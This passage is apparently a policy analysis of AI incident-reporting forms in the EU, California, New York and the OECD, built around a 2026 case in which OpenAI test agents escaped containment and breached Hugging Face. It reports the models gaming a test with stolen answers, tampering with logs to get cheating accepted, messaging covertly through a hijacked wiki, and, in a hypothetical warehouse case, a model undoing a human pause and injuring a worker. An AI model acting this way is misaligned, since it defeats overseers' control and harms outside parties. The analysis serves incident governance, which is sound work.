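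The OECD's labels fit more easily. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automated entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, classifies the harm as economic or property damage and damage to reputation, with "business" as the affected group. That entry appeared before OpenAI came forward. Two more OECD entries followed, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), so a count of entries would include this breach three times. The third entry also describes four other platforms as breached, whereas OpenAI reports that its models got into four individual accounts on four services and did not compromise the services themselves.

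### Was a report due in California?

Of the three state reporting duties, only California's was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three incident categories that require actual harm, which leaves deception of the developer.

They think some of its conditions were arguably met. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. The test was also designed to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. It was less clear whether there had been deception, because public reports in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

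The evidence of deception is now stronger. In a summary of the review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, Greenblatt says agents worked for days to get their cheating accepted and tried to tamper with logs.

The remaining obstacle is the condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries meets it. State officials said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho. A state lawyer could reasonably have argued that the breach met the condition, citing OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" that showed capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed.

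OpenAI does not appear to have sent California a critical safety incident report. These reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing. The breach might also appear in one of the periodic summaries of internal-use risk that OpenAI must send the state, which are just as hard for outsiders to see.

### Was a report due in the European Union?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters adds that the duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers only models already on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so on this reading the rules would not cover the period when a serious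 accident is most likely.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out. Hugging Face's servers were in real-world use, but OpenAI had not chosen to run a test there, and the drafters probably had planned trials in mind. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes and starts operating in the real world.

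A simpler objection is that GPT-5.6 Sol was not an experimental model. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, notes that it was a released product available in Europe and that its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI could respond that the copies in the test had reduced safeguards and were not the product it sold. That response is weaker than the one available for the research model, because the tested version and the customers' version were the same underlying model.

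Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable in the EU. On the testing exemption, their conclusion seems the better one for GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach. For the research model's part, whether it was reportable depends on how the Commission or a court treats internal use. Küsters proposes that the Commission settle this in the Code or in guidance under Article 55, or create a separate channel for accidents during pre-release testing.

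Even if the Act applied, the breach would be reportable only if it was a serious incident. Based on the facts available on 23 July, HSF Kramer thought that would depend on consequences the companies were still investigating. OpenAI's voluntary commitments are clearer than its legal duty, because it has signed the Code, whose five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks.

### What OpenAI sent to the AI Office

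Euractiv and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirm that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used the Commission's template or how many of the nine items it completed.

OpenAI may have met the Code's deadline. It learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. For OpenAI, that would mean by 21 July. But informing the Commission isn't necessarily the same as filing an initial report with seven items. If OpenAI did file one on 21 July and the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due by 18 August,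 eight days before the company published its technical report.

The reporting rules alone also gave the AI Office no way to insist on an independent investigation. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, observes that the EU regime does not require one. OpenAI voluntarily commissioned reviews from METR and Redwood Research, but GovAI considers that the limited scope of such reviews left important questions unanswered.

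### The German wiki and a disputed second report

A second case shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what a company has reported. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed their findings on 5 September.

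TNW says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report on the wiki but refused to say when it arrived, while Euractiv says that OpenAI never reported the wiki. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks by a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that when journalists questioned Regnier about the wiki on 7 September, he said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He could have meant the report on Hugging Face, which may explain why the two accounts conflict.

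Euractiv's version is somewhat more likely to be right because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents. The Commission could settle the question by saying which incidents it has reports on, without releasing the reports' contents.

In a report on the wiki, OpenAI could have supplied the dates, the chain of events and perhaps the models. But nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and TNW found no deadline that obviously applied. Taking over someone else's website might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, although the case for calling this one serious is weak because the wiki was abandoned.

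OpenAI could instead have mentioned the wiki in its final report on Hugging Face, as a connected pattern. It could also have included a third case, in which outside researchers say that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for flaws to exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report.

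### Scoring the forms against investigators' questions

Arnold and Llerena's list has ten questions once the overlapping ones are combined. Some of them come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. In the table, "yes" means a form has fields for the whole answer, and "partly" means a careful response to some field would probably include part of the answer. The last column gives what OpenAI has published.

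| Question | High-risk template | Code report | State report | OECD criteria | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How secure was the test environment? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | The models used a flaw previously unknown to OpenAI |
| What prompts and incentives did the models have? | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Many tasks were perhaps impossible, and training had reinforced some cheating |
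| How did their safeguards differ from the public versions'? | No | Partly | No | No | OpenAI had reduced them for the test |
| How did the company detect the breach, and how soon? | Partly | No | No | No | Through a security alert, eight days after the break-in |
| How did it contain the breach, and how soon? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert |
| Had similar incidents given warning? | No | Yes | No | No | A team saw unauthorized internet access in late May |
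| How soon did it alert those affected? | No | Partly | No | No | It told Hugging Face after making the connection on 20 July |
| How will testing resume, and with what safeguards? | Partly | Partly | No | No | With stricter isolation and more monitoring |
| Is any harm continuing? | Partly | Partly | No | No | It deactivated the research model |
| What is still uncertain? | Partly | Partly | No | No | It is still reviewing how it handled the early signs |

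If "yes" counts for two points and "partly" for one, the Code report scores 11 out of 20, the high-risk template 8, the OECD criteria 3 and the state report 0. Many of the "partly" ratings are debatable, but the Code report would still rank above the high-risk template without them. The comparison also favors the Code because the questions concern a model that escaped during a test, and investigators of, for example, a biased hiring tool would ask different ones.

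The states' zero is a little harsh, because a developer could answer several of these questions in its short and plain statement, and its answer about internal use would show that the public had no access to that version of the system. But none of the four fields requires any of the ten answers.

The Code's one "no" matters more than its rank suggests. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its models had broken into another company, and a Code report has no field that would reveal this delay. The draft high-risk template has one, but this incident would not have required a report on that template.

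OpenAI's blog posts contain information relevant to every question, which none of the forms would have guaranteed. But the posts are the company's own account, published when it chose. Their most damaging detail may be that one OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorized internet access in late May, but the managers handling the July security response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating. Only the Code has a field for that kind of warning.

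### What the authorities had to ask for afterwards

The AI Office wanted more information than the reports and voluntary disclosures gave, and by mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) attributes the requests to dissatisfaction with the documents the companies had volunteered. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

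In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A Code report should cover changes made in response to an incident, but it has no field for whether the company can still monitor its models well enough to detect further incidents.

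On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected, and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

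According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required the company to report each of these incidents as a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury.

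## Mapping the forms onto one common record

A company could fill in all four lists from one record of the facts, as long as it kept them separate from the legal conclusions. Converting one finished form into another works badly because few fields match fully.

The record below is an original design that no authority has published or endorsed. It combines the fields of the four lists and adds a few that none of them includes. It has a core section for every incident, modules for details that only some recipients need, and a separate filing sheet for each authority.

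### The fields of the record

"Repeating" means the company can make as many entries as it needs. Any field can also take the value "unknown", so a blank never has to mean "no".

| Core field | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | Text | Unique within the company |
| Title | Short text | Up to 100 characters |
| Summary | Free text | Facts only, with no legal classification |
| Timeline | Repeating: event, time, certainty | Event: fault began, first harm, fault ended, harm ended, outsider noticed, deployer learned, developer detected, model's role suspected, model's role confirmed, resolved. Time: date, hour and time zone. Certainty: exact, estimated |
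| Countries | Repeating choice | Standard country codes |
| Parties | Repeating: name, role, identifier, contact details | Role: model developer, system provider, representative, deployer, operator, affected party, first reporter, submitter |
| Systems and models | Repeating: name, exact version, release status, link | Release status: released, unreleased. Link: the model that each system runs on |
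| Internal use | Choice | Yes, no |
| Harm | Repeating: type, status, number, severity, affected group | Type: death, physical, psychological, infrastructure management, infrastructure operation, rights, property, financial, environmental, reputational, community, security breach, other. Status: occurred, suspected, averted. Number: a count or amount, with its unit. Severity: temporary, lasting, irreversible, with a note of facts such as a hospital stay |
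| Model behavior | Multiple choice | Loss of control, deception of the developer, unauthorized access to weights, attack on an outside system, none of these |
| Causal link | Choice | Main cause, contributing cause, failure to act, overreliance, misuse, other |
| Actions | Repeating: description, kind, date, status | Kind: ceasing, mitigation, remediation, prevention. Status: planned, done |

| Module | Field | Type | Allowed values |
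|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Identifiers | Repeating: scheme, value | EU database, catalogue, serial, batch, software, firmware |
| | Intended purpose | Free text | Any |
| | Users affected | Number | Zero or more |
| Investigation | Chain of events | Repeating dated text | Each step confirmed or suspected |
| | Root cause | Free text, category, status | Category: training data, model, interaction of systems, security, human use, other. Status: preliminary, established |
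| | Planned work | Free text, date | Any |
| | Evidence | Repeating: description, holder, file | Logs, transcripts, code, images, other |
| | Steps to reproduce | Free text | Any |
| | Related events | Repeating: record number, kind | Incident, near miss |
| | Risk assessment | Two choices, with explanation | Reviewed: yes, no. Still adequate: yes, no |
| Advice | Recommendations to authorities | Free text | Any, or "none" |
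| Statistics | Industry, business function, breadth of deployment, autonomy, tasks, usage rights, OECD principles | Repeating: name of list, value | The OECD's own lists |

The company opens a filing sheet for every law that might apply, including those under which it decides not to report.

| Filing field | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, law and form version | Choice and text | One authority per sheet |
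| Reportable | Choice, with reasons, name and time | Yes, no, undecided |
| Legal category | Choice | That law's own categories |
| Clock start | Link | One time from the timeline, or the time of the "reportable" decision |
| Deadline | Calculated time | No manual entry |
| Report status | Choice and sequence number | Initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, final, final and non-reportable |
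| Time sent; next report due | Times | Any |
| Authority's reference number | Text | As issued |
| Report as sent | Locked file | No later changes |

### Rules for using it

Software can calculate the deadlines once the timeline is complete. Lawyers can sometimes defend more than one starting time under the same law, so the safe rule is:

*Deadline = earliest defensible starting time + time allowed*

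If the company chooses a later start date for the deadline, it records its reasons on the filing sheet. The software also has to recalculate the deadline whenever the harm changes. For example, if an injured person dies, the EU limit for a high-risk system falls from 15 days to 10, and a lawyer has to decide whether those 10 days run from the injury or from the death.

Legal categories should be derived from the harm entries and never recorded in them. Software can use an entry such as "physical, occurred, one person, hospital stay" to suggest the health box on the high-risk template, the 15-day limit under the Code and "Physical" on the OECD list. It can suggest a state category only if "loss of control" or "unauthorized access to weights" also appears under model behavior, or if the numbers approach the thresholds for catastrophic risk. These remain suggestions until a named person confirms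 them.

The country field needs a rule for cases where nobody knows exactly where the incident occurred. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business, so the record should store that address separately from the place of the harm.

Each field also needs a confidentiality mark showing who may see it: anyone, affected companies, any authority, named authorities, or the company only. The value for affected companies follows Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that governments be able to warn vulnerable businesses, since one software flaw may expose many of them. Free text is harder to mark. A summary that names an injured worker and describes a secret safeguard needs a second version without those details, because restricting the whole field would also hide the useful parts.

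A mark controls only what the company sends. It doesn't bind the authority that receives the report, and it may not keep the record out of court. A company that records what each engineer knew, and when, creates good evidence against itself. That may be the strongest practical reason for lawyers to resist a record like this one.

### One warehouse accident, converted both ways

Suppose a frontier developer sells a system that assigns jobs to warehouse workers according to their past performance, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. On 6 March 2028, a supervisor in a Dutch warehouse pauses the system because a forklift lane is closed. The system's model restores its own access and sends a worker into the lane, where a forklift breaks her leg. The warehouse reports the injury to the developer on 7 March. At 10:00 on 8 March, engineers find in the logs that the model had undone the pause,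 and they switch it off.

#### From the EU form to California

On 16 March, the developer sends the AI Office a detailed report using the high-risk template. The report goes to the AI Office because the same company built the model and the system. A report to California is due by 23 March, and the developer tries to prepare it from the EU report alone.

| State field | Available from the EU report | Still needed |
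|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 to 8 March | A choice of one day, probably 6 March |
| Reasons the incident qualifies | A tick beside "Harm to a person's health" | An argument that the developer lost control of a frontier model and that this caused the injury |
| Short and plain statement | The full narrative | Shortening |
| Internal use | Nothing | "No", because a customer was using the system |

The date of detection, the product version, the root cause and the repair are missing unless the developer chooses to fit them into the statement.

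The reasons need legal judgment because the state laws don't define loss of control, and the model was still doing the job it was sold to do. If the pause button had been broken, the developer could call the accident an ordinary software fault, but the logs make that argument much weaker here. Somebody also has to confirm that the underlying model is a frontier model, since the EU template has no field for it.

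#### From New York to the EU form

In practice the developer would face the opposite problem first, because New York's 72-hour deadline is 10:00 on 11 March. Suppose it files there on 10 March. It gives the incident date as 6 March and the reason as a loss of control causing bodily injury, describes the accident in two sentences, and answers "no" for internal use. It then opens the EU template.

| Part of the EU template | Available from the state report | Blank or undecided |
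|---|---|---|
| Administrative information | 6 March as the start; "bodily injury", which suggests the health box | End date, detection, date of the decision to report, recipient, contact details |
| System information | Nothing structured | Name, version, database number, intended purpose |
| Incident information | A short narrative | Likely cause, remedial actions, number of users affected |
| Provider analysis | Nothing | Everything |

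Any bodily injury is enough for New York, but the EU requires serious harm to health, so a lawyer has to decide whether the injury qualifies. A broken leg that put the worker in hospital would qualify under the draft guidance, but the state report doesn't record whether the worker was hospitalized. The lawyer also has to decide whether the system is high-risk. The EU template has no field for the most alarming fact, that the model undid a human command, so it is recorded only if someone includes it in the narrative.

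Reducing the EU report to New York's four answers and then expanding them again would lose nearly all of its content, so a company should fill in each form from the record and never from another form. The developer could then send New York its four answers on 10 March and give the AI Office whatever it had added to the record by 16 March. It would still have to make the judgments about loss of control, serious harm and high-risk use, but it would record each one on a filing sheet with a name and a time.

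### What banks did about the same problem

Financial regulators have already built something similar. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates them, published its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* in 2025 after 18 months of work with the industry. FIRE covers cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial institutions. Its 87 items fall into four groups: who is reporting and to whom; what happened; its effects; and its cause and what the institution will do about it.

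FIRE doesn't set triggers or deadlines, which probably made it much easier to agree on. A common record for AI incidents could also leave them out, and triggers are the hardest part of AI reporting to reconcile.

Thirty-nine of the items are optional, and an authority that wants to align fully should include the other 48. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, an unofficial online guide, counts 19 essential items in an initial report, 33 in an intermediate one and 48 in the final one.

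An authority can adopt FIRE in full or in part, or just announce that it accepts reports in the format. Full alignment also requires using FIRE's answer lists, or subsets of them, and adding no local items. Where countries have their own identification schemes, FIRE stores the scheme's name beside the number. The common record adopts this method for product identifiers and the OECD's lists.

*Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute, describes a format with a data model and rules that software can use to check a report for inconsistencies. The format also has a spreadsheet version for training, not for submissions.

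According to the FSB, banks could use FIRE to translate between existing forms even if no country adopted it. Their suppliers could also use it to report incidents to the banks. Similarly, an AI developer could send a hiring company its part of the common record, so that the hiring company would know which model version to name.

Industry was less sure that uneven adoption would help. GFMA (2024), a trade association for global financial firms, warned in comments on the draft that some jurisdictions might keep their existing rules, leaving firms to build additional processes for those that adopted FIRE. It welcomed the Bank of England's decision to design a proposed reporting template to work with FIRE as far as possible, though the template is a sign of FIRE's influence more than of its adoption. The FSB plans a workshop in about 2027 to review implementation.

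FIRE is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. It defines an operational incident by its adverse impact on "an entity" that then has to respond and recover, and a bank usually knows a good deal about its own outage. An AI developer may know much less about the incident it reports, because it often has to report harm to people outside the company, at a site it has never visited, through a product that another company sold.

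### The EU's proposed single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports. The proposal is part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that postponed the high-risk rules. ENISA would run the portal, which would forward each report to the right national body.

A shared portal doesn't require shared fields. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, organizations reporting under NIS2 would keep the same triggers, contents and deadlines, and only the channel would change. A company with three reporting duties could still have to provide three sets of answers through one portal.

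The portal doesn't appear to cover the AI Act. EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, lists NIS2, DORA, CER, the General Data Protection Regulation and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act to be added. It also asked for more consistent deadlines and one mandatory template, which matters more for AI reporting than the portal does.

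Several governments opposed a central portal. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out an alternative in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026): an EU website would provide information, while national bodies would still receive reports directly. The objectors cited the system's complexity and security risks, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Estonia suggested a common open-source solution.

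The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position replaces the central portal with one entry point in each country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes a further aim of moving "towards a harmonised framework for incident notification". Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees had published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but the Parliament had still not settled its position in October.

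CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, makes a good argument against the central portal. Under laws such as NIS2, one member state typically supervises a company, so few European companies need to report the same incident in several countries. That argument is much weaker for high-risk AI, because Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports to the authorities wherever the incident occurred. A faulty hiring tool could require reports in a dozen countries, so the AI Act would benefit from a single portal more than some of the laws on the list.

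### When a federal report can replace a state one

California and New York can each designate a federal standard to replace their own reporting rules. The standard must be at least as strict as the state's rules and aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead. Neither state appears to have designated one yet.

The standard can be a law, a regulation or a "guidance document". A federal agency could therefore publish voluntary guidance on incident reports, and a state could accept it. A developer that had opted in would then have to follow the guidance, because failing to meet it would violate state law.

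The two clauses differ in what the office has to compare. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the federal standard must match the requirements of the whole reporting section, including the four fields. In the New York State Senate's text, the clause refers only to subdivision three, which contains the deadlines and the emergency warning. The four fields are in subdivision one, so on a literal reading, New York could accept a federal report that didn't mention internal use, provided it arrived quickly enough.

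Unlike New York, California doesn't ask for a copy of the federal report, so a developer that opted in could report an incident only to the federal government. That incident might then never appear in California's yearly summary, which covers incidents that the state's own office has reviewed.

#### The White House commitments

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 doesn't appear to create anything the states could designate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to which the internal team and auditor report. The accord is voluntary, and none of these layers requires companies to report incidents to the government.

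The companies have since set dates for carrying it out. They are due to hire auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The standards could still define an incident or prescribe an internal log, and either would make the common record easier to fill in. An auditor might also ask to see such a log.

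There may be a separate federal duty. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a binding rule, announced on 9 October, requiring all AI companies to report security incidents to federal agencies and fix them. That account is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, the states would need to check that the rule is aimed at catastrophic risk and is at least as strict as their own before accepting it.

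### Sending confidential reports abroad

Using identical forms wouldn't give each government access to the others' reports. California's list of bodies the state may share incident reports with doesn't include foreign regulators. New York's term "other governmental entities" might include the EU's AI Office, though the legislators may have meant only American bodies.

In the other direction, Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. They argue that the United States and its close allies would gain from such an arrangement with little regulatory burden. Because California isn't a country, the natural partner would be the federal government, which could then decide what to pass on to the states.

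An agreement would also need a shared definition of "confidential". New York's public-records exemption, for example, wouldn't bind a foreign court. The FSB recommends that authorities protect the FIRE reports they forward as carefully as other sensitive information. A confidentiality mark on each field would let an official send another country the description of an attack without the victims' names or the developer's trade secrets.

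The company can avoid most of these obstacles by sending its own report to each authority, with the same record number on all of them. Two regulators with that number could at least establish that they were discussing the same accident. This works only when each authority receives a report. California would not receive one about the theft of model weights that is reportable in the EU but not in California, unless the company volunteered it.

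### Would a common form end up too thin or too heavy?

One objection to harmonizing the forms is that governments will settle on the requirements of the least demanding form. New York's experience supports this objection. When the state adopted California's definition of an incident in March 2026, it dropped its requirement to report dangerous events that had not yet hurt anyone.

The opposite is also plausible, because FIRE lets each authority make optional items essential. A bank that answers to several authorities could have to report most of the 87 items, even if none of those authorities wanted more than 60. The FSB seems aware of this risk, since it tells authorities to take care not to add to firms' difficulties at the start of an incident.

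A common record with a small core and optional modules would address much of this problem. California could keep its short report and the AI Office could keep its root cause analysis, while both defined "date" and "model version" the same way. Sharing definitions wouldn't require anyone to add or remove questions.

The reply is less convincing once the core becomes law. Legislators might treat it as sufficient and never add a module, or agencies might make every module compulsory because extra fields create no work for them. It would help to limit the first report to the core, with modules due later, and to require agencies to state what they will do with the answers to any module they make compulsory.

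FIRE keeps its format from growing by allowing no extra local items under full alignment, but that rule would be too rigid for AI. The breach of Hugging Face involved many copies of two models working together, and only the OECD's list had a field for that. If regulators reviewed the format every two years, it would miss several generations of models. It would be better to let an agency add a trial field for a year, publish its definition, and drop the field if officials didn't use it.

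GFMA's worry about additional processes also applies here, because a common form that only some governments accept is one more form to complete. The record avoids this problem because no government has to accept it. A developer could start keeping one now, before New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027. DIGIT could help by adopting California's definition of the date of an incident before publishing a form.
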